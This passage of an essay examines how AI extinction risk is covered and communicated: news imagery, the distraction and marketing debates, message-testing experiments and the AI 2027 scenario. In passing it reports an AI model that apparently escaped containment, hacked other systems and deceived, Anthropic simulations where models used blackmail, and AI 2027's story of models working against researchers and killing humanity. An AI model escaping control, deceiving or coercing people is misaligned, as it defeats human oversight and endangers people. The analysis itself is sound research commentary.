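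The definition of "superintelligence" also became broader. The statement's introduction defines it as AI that would significantly outperform all humans at "essentially all" cognitive tasks. This became "most" tasks in the institute's own press release and "many" in the CBS News story. AI already outperforms people at many tasks, so someone who read only that story could reasonably have thought the statement called for a ban on existing systems such as ChatGPT.

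### Robots and the Terminator

Neither statement mentions robots, but TheWrap's *AI Leaders Warn* illustrated the 2023 statement with robots stuck in mud, and AppleInsider used HAL 9000, the computer that kills astronauts in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. More generally, Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* mentions articles about AI that carry stills from the *Terminator* films. The website AI Myths calls such images "ubiquitous" and counts pictures of robots among the most visible misconceptions about AI.

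Editors' use of robot pictures is understandable, because AI is hard to photograph. According to Reuters Institute's *What's wrong with the robots?*, the usual alternatives are photographs of screens or lines of code on a blue background. But a picture of a robot suggests that the danger has a body and that we would see it coming. Pictures of the Terminator may also encourage the mistaken idea that the argument depends on machines that hate us. HAL is a fairly good illustration, because it is software that controls a ship and turns on the crew when they plan to disconnect it. None of these writers measured whether the pictures change what readers believe.

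The people arguing about AI bring up films themselves. The Center for AI Safety's website compared one of its scenarios, in which people come to depend on machines for everything, to *Wall-E*. The linguist Emily Bender dismissed the 2023 statement, saying we should worry about the harm companies are doing now, not about Skynet, the villain of the *Terminator* films. When people in the technology industry signed a more optimistic letter that July, Taylor (2023) quoted a supporter who said it showed that they did not expect "the nightmare scenario of evil robot overlords".

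Science fiction irritated researchers well before these statements. Most of the experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* thought the dominant stories about AI came from novelists and Hollywood rather than from the technology. One complained that superintelligence is easy to talk about because books by Nick Bostrom and Max Tegmark tell such wonderful stories about it, but that this doesn't make it the greatest risk.

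### How much of the news is about extinction

Critics such as the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt accuse journalists of giving extinction too much prominence. The best recent count gives this criticism only limited support. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, collected 31,252 English-language articles about AI from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used the AI model GPT-4o to find the 12,385 articles that reported harm from AI and to sort the harms into seven categories. Its classifications closely matched the researchers' own on a sample they had sorted by hand.

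In the United States, 37% of the articles about harm covered social, economic or environmental damage, and 31% covered misuse by people. Only 20% covered failures of AI systems, a category that includes dangerous abilities and loss of control. That figure overstates the coverage of extinction, because it would also include an article about a chatbot with flimsy safeguards. But an article about terrorists using AI to make a biological weapon would probably count as misuse, so the study can't show exactly how much of the news was about existential risk.

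When left-leaning American outlets covered AI failures, they tended to describe systems that did not work well enough, while right-leaning ones concentrated on systems that might become powerful enough to "annihilat[e] humankind" or escape control. This may surprise people who think of AI safety as a cause of the left. However, Allaham and colleagues give examples of this contrast rather than counts, and only about 460 of the articles came from outlets rated right-wing rather than centre-right.

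The researchers could not collect articles behind paywalls, and they counted a front-page story the same as a short item few people saw. Their sample ends a year before the 2025 statement, so it can't show whether the press has since become more interested in extinction.

### Whether the warnings distract from present harms

Many critics object less to the signatories' beliefs than to the attention their warning takes from other problems. Biased software already affects people's lives, they argue, while extinction is a prediction. Newspapers have limited space and lawmakers have limited time, so attention to superintelligence leaves less for people whom a computer has wrongly refused a loan. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, told the BBC that AI was "nowhere near capable enough" for the disaster scenarios and that they had distracted attention from near-term harms. He was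 talking about the AI of 2023, so his point about capability is now more dated than his point about distraction.

*Nature* made a similar complaint in an editorial that June. A committee of Britain's House of Lords also called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and warned policymakers not to be distracted by them, although it did not rule out a catastrophe. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, which reports the committee's view, objects on behalf of poorer countries that rich ones worry about future suffering "while remaining ignorant of actual suffering", and gives the example of misinformation in Kenya.

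Hendrycks replied that societies can deal with several risks at once, and that fixing some of today's problems would help with later ones. In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), the philosopher Huw Price argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident in every ten million flights. Price suggests that we should tolerate no more risk than that when the whole species is in danger, so anyone who wants to dismiss the threat must be almost certain that it isn't real. He says *Nature*'s editors could not have had the expertise to be that certain.

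This is a good answer to people who want to ignore existential risk altogether, but it is less helpful to an editor deciding how to divide a page, because a risk can deserve some attention and still get too much. McKibben had a personal reason to worry that a new emergency might draw attention away from climate change. He signed anyway, saying that he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years ago and hoped it might deal with one of these challenges in time.

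### An experimental test of the distraction claim

Some of this disagreement is about facts researchers can check. If warnings about extinction distract people, those who read them should become less concerned about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this between February and June 2024 in three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, 1,500 of them British and the rest American.

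The researchers randomly assigned participants to read five headlines with short introductions, or to read nothing. One group read about existential threats, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third about AI's benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the tone would be the same across topics. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

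The existential headlines made people more worried about existential risk, raising ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The table shows the same headlines' effect on ratings of immediate harms. Hoes and Gilardi tested dozens of hypotheses, some of which would appear to be supported by chance, so they adjusted their p-values to compensate. Researchers usually treat a p-value below 0.05 as a sign that chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

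| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Effect of existential headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

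Only one of the seven numbers is negative, the direction that distraction would produce. It is the largest effect in the table and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, so it would be concerning on its own, but the third experiment had more participants and found no such drop. The only clear effect is positive, and suggests that a warning about extinction may make people slightly more worried about AI in general.

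Participants also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them, even after reading about catastrophe. They expected both kinds of harm to have about the same impact if they happened, even though existential harms could kill everyone.

The experiments have some of the usual weaknesses. Participants came from an online panel and read the headlines only once, while newspaper readers may see such stories for years. Participants could also rate every danger highly, whereas editors have limited space and ministers have limited parliamentary time. To test whether discussion of long-term risks distracts editors and ministers from present ones, researchers would have to look at budgets, laws and front pages. Hoes was suitably careful when she told the University of Zurich that such discussion is "not automatically" at the expense of present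 risks.

### Whether the warnings are marketing

A company's warning that its product might kill everyone seems strange unless the warning is good for business. The columnist Brian Merchant argued in March 2023 that "apocalyptic doomsaying" about AI's power was useful marketing for a chief executive like Altman. Businesses would presumably expect a program that powerful to be useful to them. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) repeated Merchant's argument on the day the statement came out, and Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* suggested that the statement was hype.

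Companies might also want to influence the law. The writer Alex Kantrowitz noted that the Center for AI Safety's funding was opaque, and speculated that its campaign was connected with AI executives' calls for regulation. Facebook had previously asked for regulation and was then included when politicians wrote the rules. Two weeks before the statement, Altman had asked the Senate to regulate AI, and he supported licences for the makers of the most advanced models, which a rich company could easily afford even if a small competitor couldn't.

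*Nature*'s editors thought that talk of all-powerful AI "weakens arguments for regulating the industry". This seems to contradict Kantrowitz, but both could be right if companies hope for light rules on future systems instead of strict rules on the ones they sell now. That is the most plausible version of the charge, and the 2023 statement fits it quite well because it required nothing of the companies whose heads signed it.

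Even so, a marketing motive doesn't explain why most of the signatories signed. Many were professors with no AI product to sell, and Hinton had just left Google to speak more freely. Altman had called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival in a 2015 blog post, months before he co-founded OpenAI. If fear were good marketing, other companies should have used it too, but Meta's leaders did not sign. Its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, said that AI researchers mostly responded to such prophecies by "face palming". Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told *Wired* that June that he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of human-level AI.

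Much of the industry also opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have imposed safety duties on the makers of the largest models. This is evidence against the idea that AI companies want regulation in general, though a company that hoped for favourable rules would still oppose unfavourable ones.

The charge that these warnings are marketing fits the 2025 statement much less well. A company gains little from a campaign to prohibit what it is trying to build, and the heads of the AI companies did not sign. The charge also doesn't easily explain people who lose money by speaking out, such as Jacob Coxon, who forfeited equity when resigning from Anthropic in September 2026.

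A chief executive may sincerely fear a technology and also welcome that fear's effect on the share price, so Altman's signature is weak evidence about the danger. But without the signatories who worked for AI companies, the 2023 list would still include Hinton, Bengio and Russell.

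## Tests of which messages about AI risk persuade people

A message about AI risk can make people more worried, win their support for a law, or get them to act, but success at one doesn't guarantee success at the others. In a poll of 3,008 registered American voters that ended on 3 June 2026, 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that a quarter of all voters said extinction was likely but didn't name AI as a top issue. About 2% gave both answers, so people who expected extinction were hardly more likely than other voters to treat AI as a priority. The title's "don't care" is too strong, since a voter can care about AI and still put rent and healthcare first.

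Campaigners and researchers have tested which messages about AI risk persuade people. Their results are hard to compare because some tests measured worry, some measured support for policies, and only a few came close to measuring action. Several of the testers also want the public to worry more, so their methods deserve a close look.

### Jobs and children against extinction

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wanted to know which warnings would make Americans sign a petition or contact a representative. In October 2025 they tested 18 short messages on 1,063 people, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each respondent saw 15 sets of four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling message in each set.

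In maximum difference scaling, a message's score rises when people pick it as the most compelling and falls when they pick it as the least compelling. If people pick it equally often as each, its score is about zero. The method's advantage is that it forces respondents to choose, whereas on an ordinary rating scale they could call all 18 messages very persuasive.

Messages about jobs scored highest on average, and messages about children also did well. Existential risk came last and was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups, although it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

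Three messages are a small sample for judging a theme. The mental health theme would have averaged about zero without one odd message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real. Similarly, people may have disliked the three specific messages about existential risk more than the subject itself.

The scores also show only which messages people preferred to the others. Every group saw a message and nobody had to sign anything, so the ranking could have been the same whether all 18 messages would have led people to sign petitions or none would. In the researchers' focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected their worry with politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. Jobs, the theme that won the test, may therefore produce less action than its score suggests.

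Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three barriers that make extinction a weak theme. People avoid thinking about their own deaths, and may dismiss a message that reminds them of death. They underestimate exponential growth, so a story about rapid progress in AI sounds unrealistic. They also engage more easily with things they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has experienced an AI takeover. The researchers acknowledge that they had no direct evidence that these barriers apply to AI. The claim about death is the hardest to accept, because if it were right we would expect people to dismiss messages about AI catastrophe, but people who read them in experiments have generally become more worried.

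Internet searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the extinction warnings of 2023, then rose in August 2025, when the press covered the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had been talking to a chatbot. This fits the claim that people respond to harm they can picture, but search data can't show why people searched or whether they did anything afterwards.

The researchers were not neutral. They work for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and they use their paper to argue for mobilising the public as well as to report a test. The ranking supports the kind of campaign they recommend. But they write that warnings of mortal danger first moved them to act, so they had no obvious reason to hope the test would show that such warnings fail.

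A British trial used a better design, randomly assigning 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI. Social Change Lab, a group that studies social movements, had planned experiments in Britain and the United States in its funding proposal *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, and the British trial took place in March 2026. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), an essay by a technology founder, reports the results. On an index combining measures of participants' willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, jobs 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14.

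The extinction message came last again, but the jobs message did much worse than in the American test. The two countries may differ, or people may find a message about jobs compelling without feeling that they can do much about it. The scores are index values, so a 14 doesn't mean that 14% of readers would act. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. A signature is much better evidence than a stated intention, but the figure covers the whole trial and doesn't show which message produced the most signatures.

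The essay's other evidence is weaker. It compares the biggest protest by PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, with a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town. The protest, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people, and the petition collected over 1,800 signatures, but signing a petition is far easier than travelling to a protest. The essay also says, citing the Seismic Foundation, that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. That fall is doubtful because Trippenbach and colleagues, who cite the same foundation's survey, say such concern has stayed at around 60%.

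### Whether support for one concern helps with another

Advocates could talk about jobs and children if people respond best to those topics, but they may then get laws about those topics. Parental controls on chatbots, for example, would not stop an AI system from escaping human control. A reader of Transformer, a newsletter about AI, made this objection to an article in favor of giving unemployed people a larger voice in AI safety. The reader wrote that losing work to AI is a real problem, but not a safety problem.

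The two concerns can also conflict. A worldwide halt to AI development might cause a recession, which would give someone who joined a campaign to protect jobs good reason to leave. People also do not necessarily move from one concern to the other. One PauseAI campaigner had expected them to, much as people who become vegan for the environment often come to care about animals. The campaigner changed their mind after an appeal in a Facebook group of 80,000 artists opposed to generative AI recruited nobody.

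Trippenbach and colleagues reply that many of the same rules, such as independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers, would help with both kinds of harm. If lawmakers respond to chatbots that have harmed teenagers by requiring companies to test chatbots before release, regulators gain staff, powers and experience that they could later use on more dangerous systems. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* gives the example of Britain's Online Safety Act, which followed the death of a teenager, Molly Russell, who had seen harmful material on Instagram. The act went far beyond the harm that prompted it, and the government has since extended it to AI chatbots.

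This is a good reply for rules that address both problems, but not for someone who wants to prohibit superintelligence, because no child safety law leads naturally to that. Trippenbach and colleagues admit that a campaign could stall after winning age limits on chatbots, and say that advocates would have to keep connecting each harm to the need for broader rules. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* makes a related case for a broad coalition, arguing that people worried about existential risk issued their warnings before they had built a movement that could turn anxiety and anger into political action.

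*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (Engagious, 2026) describes two rounds of tests in which people turned a dial as they listened to show how they felt about each part of a message. Engagious ran the tests with conservative and liberal men and women in July and August 2026. In the first round, participants supported six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies included government testing of AI systems and a requirement that companies be able to switch their AI off in a crisis. Advocates of these policies may not need to persuade people that AI could cause extinction.

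The first round was less successful at making catastrophe seem plausible. The script relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced these warnings with an account of a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped the closed environment meant to contain it, hacked others and acted deceptively. Most participants had not heard of this, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that they stopped seeing warnings about future dangers as fearmongering.

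The incident probably helped, but these were focus groups without random assignment, and the script changed in other ways too. For example, the second version acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction, and participants responded by mentioning *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and several episodes of *Star Trek*. These stories, which researchers often complain about, seem to have given people a familiar way to think about the incident.

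Conservatives accepted regulation reluctantly and preferred specific measures to "more regulation". Some conservative men worried that China would not restrain itself if the United States did, but most of them supported a binding international agreement.

### Fear and hope

Many advocates worry that frightening people will make them give up. A survey experiment for an Oxford master's dissertation tested this by randomly assigning 1,200 Americans to four groups. Three groups read versions of an article saying that AI was advancing rapidly and could lead to catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One version described only the dangers, another also described promising efforts to reduce them, and a third moved from fear to hope. The fourth group was a control.

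The frightening article raised people's ratings of existential risk the most, and the hopeful one the least. On a scale from 1 to 7, 9% of those who read the frightening article gave the risk the highest rating, compared with 2% of the control group. They were also only a third as likely as the control group to give it the lowest rating. But readers found the frightening article less credible than the others, which seems to have limited its effect.

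Fear also did the most to increase support for a six-month pause in some AI development. Readers who felt more hopeful were less likely to support one, which makes sense, because someone who thinks researchers are already solving the problem has less reason to stop them.

The results were different for regulation. All three articles increased support for a federal agency that would regulate AI roughly as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Support was highest after the hopeful article, but the differences between the three were small enough to be due to chance. The hopeful article doesn't seem to have raised support by making readers feel hopeful. Its readers were more likely to believe that regulation would work, and this belief appeared to matter even more than fear. Someone who fears AI can still see no point in an agency that companies will ignore. One woman in the Engagious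 groups asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?"

The student assigned the articles at random, but not the feelings and beliefs people had after reading them, so those feelings and beliefs may not have caused people's support for regulation. Someone who already trusted the government might, because of that trust, have both thought regulation would work and supported it, whatever the article said. There was also only one article for each tone, so features other than tone could have affected the results. The student acknowledged testing too many things without firm hypotheses.

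Both the frightening and the hopeful versions of the article slightly increased people's stated willingness to read or talk about AI risk in the following six months. This suggests that strong feelings of either kind encourage people to engage with the subject. But the experiment did not measure whether people followed through, and most people read less than they intend to.

Support for AI regulation is already high, so it may depend less on the message than advocates think. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a poll that asked about several policies in more than one way and usually presented each option with the strongest objection to it. Support for oversight persisted across the wordings. The institute campaigns for regulation, but including the strongest objection in the question is a fair way to test whether support is shallow.

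### News stories about extinction

In December 2022, the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to make the public aware of such risks, tested real news items on 500 Americans and Dutch people in ten surveys of 50 people each. Participants listed the three events they thought most likely to cause human extinction in the next century, read an article or watched a video about AI, and then made the list again. Across the surveys, 40% of participants added AI or moved it up their list. The average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

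In April 2023 the group tested seven more items on 350 Americans. The share who added AI or moved it up ranged from about 30% for two Fox News items to 52% for one from *The Economist*. The average estimate of the chance of extinction rose by 4 to 11 percentage points, with the largest increase after an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky in *Time*. Concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

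The Existential Risk Observatory suggests that trusted outlets persuade better. More than 80% of participants had at least some trust in *The Economist*, CNBC, CNN and *Time*, compared with about 58% for Fox News. The explanation is plausible, but the outlets also published different stories featuring different people. A better test would show each group the same article under a different outlet's logo. The groups were also so small that *The Economist*'s 52% and CNN's 48% differ by two people.

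The main problem is that no comparison group made the list twice without seeing the news in between. Someone who has just read that AI could cause extinction may list it because it is fresh in their mind, without thinking it any more likely than before. In the first study, the researchers also counted people whose estimates fell as showing no effect. If slightly careless answering led 20% of people to give a higher number the second time and 20% a lower one, this method would suggest that the news item had raised awareness in 20% of readers, even if the average had not changed.

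Events outside the experiments also appear to have shifted opinion. Before seeing any news item, 6.9% of participants mentioned AI in December 2022 and 12.3% did in April 2023. ChatGPT had become famous in the meantime. The comparison isn't exact, because the first sample included Dutch people and the second did not.

Persuasion may also be weaker when people hear both sides. PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*, a machine-written summary, describes a survey of about 570 people. Arguments for AI risk raised their estimates of existential risk by only 1.3% on average. When participants also saw counterarguments, more of them lowered their estimates than raised them. If the summary is accurate, tests of one-sided articles overstate how much a warning persuades people in public, where critics can answer it. The results also depended on how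 participants entered their estimates, such as in a text box or with a slider.

### Stories about one person

Charities have long known that a photograph of one hungry child raises more money than a statistic about millions. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes a test of whether stories about individuals also raise more concern about AI than statistics do. The researchers wrote pairs of short stories about risks including biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons. One story in each pair was about an individual victim, and the other gave statistics on the size of the problem. The 1,794 participants, from the United States, Britain and Australia, each read one story and rated their concern about AI risks before and after.

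Concern rose after every kind of story, but more after stories about individuals. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.016) but tiny, with a coefficient of 0.06. Participants found the stories about individuals more vivid, and this accounted for about two thirds of the difference. A caption in the write-up describes these stories as less vivid, but this is probably a mistake, since the reported statistics agree with the text.

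Existential risk is a hard subject for this kind of story because it has no victims yet. But a writer can make a future danger vivid. The most compelling story was an invented one about a person harmed by a nerve agent that AI had designed, while the others came from news reports. A murderer with a nerve agent is easy to imagine, though. None of the stories the researchers name is about a system that slowly gains control of companies and governments, so they don't show whether readers can become as concerned about that.

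A newer approach makes the reader the main character. *The As-If Machine* (2026) describes two preregistered experiments in which participants worked with an AI system to write a story that applied a distant policy risk to their own lives. The risks felt closer to them than to people who read a standard story. The researchers warn that more detail doesn't always make a story more convincing, because one wrong detail about the reader's life can spoil it. They also warn that the method could make a manufactured risk feel as close as a real one. That should concern anyone who uses such stories to explain AI risk, because a story that is equally persuasive whether or not the danger is real doesn't help readers judge if it is.

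People who promote AI have also found that concrete messages work better. *Persuasion with Precision* (2026), a report by the consultancy Teneo on how to win the argument for AI in Britain, included a randomised test on 2,004 adults. Modest promises, such as shorter waiting times in the National Health Service, persuaded more people than dramatic visions of a transformed society. Messages about extinction may therefore have done poorly in other tests less because people fear death than because they generally prefer claims they can picture and check.

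### Describing AI as if it were human

Critics of AI hype often say that phrases like "the model wants" or "the model thinks" make people overestimate what AI can do. Warnings about existential risk use many such phrases. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this language changes readers' views.

People without a background in computing each read one of five packets of articles, assigned at random. The packets were seven or eight pages long. Two were about large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and two were about recommendation systems, which suggest films or products. For each technology, one packet described the system in human terms and the other gave the same information without human terms. The fifth, the "Doomsday" packet, warned of severe risks. It included a report on Geoffrey Hinton's departure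 from Google and an account of Anthropic's simulations in which AI models used blackmail. The analysis covered the 815 people who passed a reading test, 97 of whom had read the Doomsday packet.

Human-sounding language made little or no difference. On most questions, Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data, favoured the hypothesis that the wording had no effect. The study tested only a single reading session, so years of hearing about machines that "want" things might still have some influence. But someone who writes "the AI seeks power" to keep a sentence short is probably not misleading readers much by that choice alone.

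The Doomsday packet did make readers think AI was worse for society, and it lowered their confidence that testing could make AI safe. The Bayes factor for confidence in testing was about 37, meaning that the data were about 37 times more likely if views had changed than if they had not. For societal impact it was over 147,000. Readers blamed users and developers for harm about as much as before. The content of a warning therefore seems to matter more than whether it describes AI in human terms.

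For the possibility that humans might lose control of AI, the evidence of any change was inconclusive. Hou and colleagues asked about this with different statements before and after the reading, and scored agreement on a five-point scale. These are the average scores:

| Packet | Before reading | After reading |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, human terms | 3.17 | 2.88 |
| Language models, other terms | 3.23 | 2.81 |
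| Recommendation systems, human terms | 3.19 | 2.44 |
| Recommendation systems, other terms | 3.18 | 2.49 |
| Doomsday | 3.21 | 3.07 |

Agreement with the statements about losing control fell in every group, probably because the statements shown after reading were more extreme. Before reading, people considered whether they might rely too much on AI, and afterwards whether they might be unable to turn it off. The slight drop in the last row therefore probably doesn't mean that articles about catastrophe made people less worried. Agreement fell least in the Doomsday group, who read these articles, so they ended up more worried compared with the other groups. The researchers did not report this comparison as a result because they tested the change in the Doomsday group only against zero.

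### Why 79% is not the effect of a message

Wilson's *Effective AI Outreach* describes a pilot study in which 100 Americans read one of four short texts about AI risk. The texts presented experts' fears, AI systems that take their goals too literally, an analogy with an eight-year-old who must hire someone to run a huge company, or a story in which people gradually lose control. After spending about three minutes on the survey, 79% of participants said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks. A result like this can look smaller next to a comparison group. Wilson concludes that it is very feasible to influence public opinion on AI.

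The 79% figure doesn't show whether that is true, because everyone read a warning and we don't know what they would have said without one. Wilson asked participants whether the reading had affected their concern, which suggests that it should have. He offered one answer for less concern, one for no change and three for more, so a person who clicked at random would have reported more concern 60% of the time. Twenty of the 100 participants were his friends and family, who had listened to him talk about AI risk for months and presumably wanted his project to go well.

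When Wilson compared the four texts, the story about gradual loss of control scored highest, averaging 1.88 on a scale where 3 meant "much more concerned", and the text about literal goals scored lowest, at 1.24. These differences could be due to chance (p = 0.18). The medium effect size Wilson reports measures how much the four texts differed from one another. Wilson takes it as evidence that reading the texts moved people, but it would be zero even if all four had raised concern by the same large amount.

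The same caution applies to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a survey of people who had chosen to attend a Harvard book talk.

A better version of Wilson's study would randomly assign some people to read a warning and others to read an equally long text on another subject, such as the history of railways. Both groups would then answer the same neutral question, such as how concerned they are about AI on a scale from 0 to 10. If the average were 5.9 among those who read the warning and 5.5 among the others, the warning's effect would be 0.4 points, regardless of how many readers said it changed their minds.

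A small study can easily miss an effect of that size. If people's answers have a standard deviation of 2 points, 0.4 points is 0.2 standard deviations. A common rule of thumb for the number of people needed in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting an effect, is 16 divided by the square of the effect in standard deviations. Here that is 16 ÷ 0.04, or 400 people per group. Wilson had 25 people for each text, enough to reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more, which would be a very large effect for three minutes of reading.

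The researchers should then ask both groups again a few weeks later, ideally in a survey that seems unrelated to the first. If the averages are now 5.6 and 5.5, three quarters of the effect is gone. Detecting what remains would take about 6,400 people per group, which helps explain why so few researchers try. Researchers would also have to check that similar people came back from each group, since people alarmed by the warning might be more willing to answer more questions about AI.

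Large follow-ups are possible. Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) tested ways of protecting American voters from false claims about elections. They surveyed 5,432 voters shortly before the 2024 election and 4,385 in a second wave about one to three weeks later. A similar study of AI risk could include several articles on each theme, so that the result didn't depend on one badly written text. In the second wave, before mentioning AI, researchers could ask people which issues matter most to them. They could also include a link to a real petition and count how many people in each group sign it.

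## AI 2027: a forecast told as a story

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a story in which AI companies automate their own research and lose control of what they have built. The group's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI the year before. *AI 2027* gave dates, numbers and characters to a danger that other warnings had described in a single sentence. Millions of people came across the story, and many assumed the forecasters expected all this to happen in 2027, although they thought it would probably take longer.

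### The plot

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company a few months ahead of its rivals. In early 2026 OpenBrain uses its own AI, Agent-1, to improve its training methods 50% faster than it could without it. Agent-1 then helps to build Agent-2, which triples the pace by January 2027. OpenBrain's safety team finds that if Agent-2 escaped, it might be able to hack into other computers, copy itself there and avoid detection, but the team doesn't know whether it would. Meanwhile China, which is short of chips, starts merging its AI companies' research and plans to steal OpenBrain's model.

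Later in 2027, researchers find signs that a newer model is working against them, and the story splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain carries on because it fears losing to China, and in 2030 its AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain goes back to a weaker system that its researchers can monitor. Humanity survives and prospers, though a handful of people end up with enormous power.

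The authors wrote the race ending first, then added the other to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point. They say neither is a recommendation. *AI 2027* draws on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out the decisions of companies and governments, and on comments from more than 100 readers. The blogger Scott Alexander then rewrote the draft to make it more engaging.

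### What a story explains and what it distorts

Someone who read the 22-word statement of 2023 might reasonably have asked how a computer program could kill anyone. *AI 2027* gives one possible answer as a sequence of events. It shows each model speeding up work on the next, which is easier to follow than a remark about exponential growth. The characters also help readers see why people who fear AI keep building it, since most of us can understand a manager who is afraid to stop because a competitor is two months behind.

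Adding detail to a story makes it easier to believe but less likely to come true. In the early 1980s the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off relations the following year, and asked another group how likely a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in relations was. The second group gave the higher probability, even though their scenario included a break in relations and so could not be more likely than a break alone.

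A story becomes less likely with each step it adds. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is an 80% chance that a company automates most of its research in 2027. If it does, there is a 60% chance that China steals the model, then a 50% chance that the researchers catch their AI working against them, and then a 50% chance that the company carries on anyway. The chance of all four is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.12, or 12%, even though each step is at least 50% likely once the earlier ones have happened.

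But the danger doesn't depend on every detail. Without the theft, and with the other numbers unchanged, the chance of the remaining three events is 20%, and OpenBrain's AI is no safer. Refuting any one of Carlsmith's six premises refutes his argument, but showing that China could never steal the model would only rule out one event in AI 2027. Readers can also easily make the opposite mistake and think the warning must be sound because the plot is coherent.

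Kokotajlo did not expect events to follow the plot of *AI 2027*. In a note introducing it, he said the AI Futures Project was highly uncertain and hoped the story would "rhyme with reality". *AI 2027* compares the scenario to the US military's war games about a conflict over Taiwan. The group also wanted its predictions to be precise enough for others to check.

### Who read it and who watched it

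The story got attention from the press and policy specialists almost at once. The Star's column *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) called it "rigorously researched science fiction". The columnist also spoke to Ali Farhadi, head of the Allen Institute for AI, who did not think the forecast was grounded in scientific evidence. Within two weeks Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland were discussing it on a podcast for national security lawyers (Frazier, Kokotajlo and colleagues, *Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland on Their AI 2027 Report*, 2025). Few warnings about AI reach anyone as senior as the US vice president, but in May 2025 JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read this one.

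Far more people came across the story on YouTube. That summer AI in Context, a channel run by the effective altruist careers organisation 80,000 Hours, released a video in which a presenter uses a board game to tell the story. It had about 8.9 million views by the end of the year. Viewers praised the production and the presenter, though some called the video speculative or alarmist. One critic complained that it did not make clear how heavily the forecast relied on its authors' own guesses. Retellings of forecasts often risk losing such caveats, because they are less entertaining than the story.

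### How much attention a dollar buys

Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen tried to work out in 2025 whether such videos were good value. They had a practical reason, since Chen's organisation, Manifund, raises money for AI safety videos. Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, begins with the total time people spend watching a channel and divides it by the cost of making the videos, including the value of unpaid work. He then multiplies by three ratings:

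- **Audience** is 1 for a person picked at random from the whole world, and higher for viewers who have more influence or might work on the problem.
- **Fidelity** measures how well the video gets an important message across, compared with an average video by Robert Miles, an early and well-known AI safety YouTuber.
- **Alignment** runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the message matches what the person doing the rating wants viewers to hear.

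For example, Abramovitch estimated that people had watched Miles's own channel for 31.6 million minutes and that it had cost $1 million ($100,000 a year for ten years), or about one dollar for every 32 minutes watched. He rated the audience at 12, partly because several people told him that Miles's videos had helped bring them into AI safety. Fidelity is 1 by definition, so if alignment were also rated 1, the channel would score about 380 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar.

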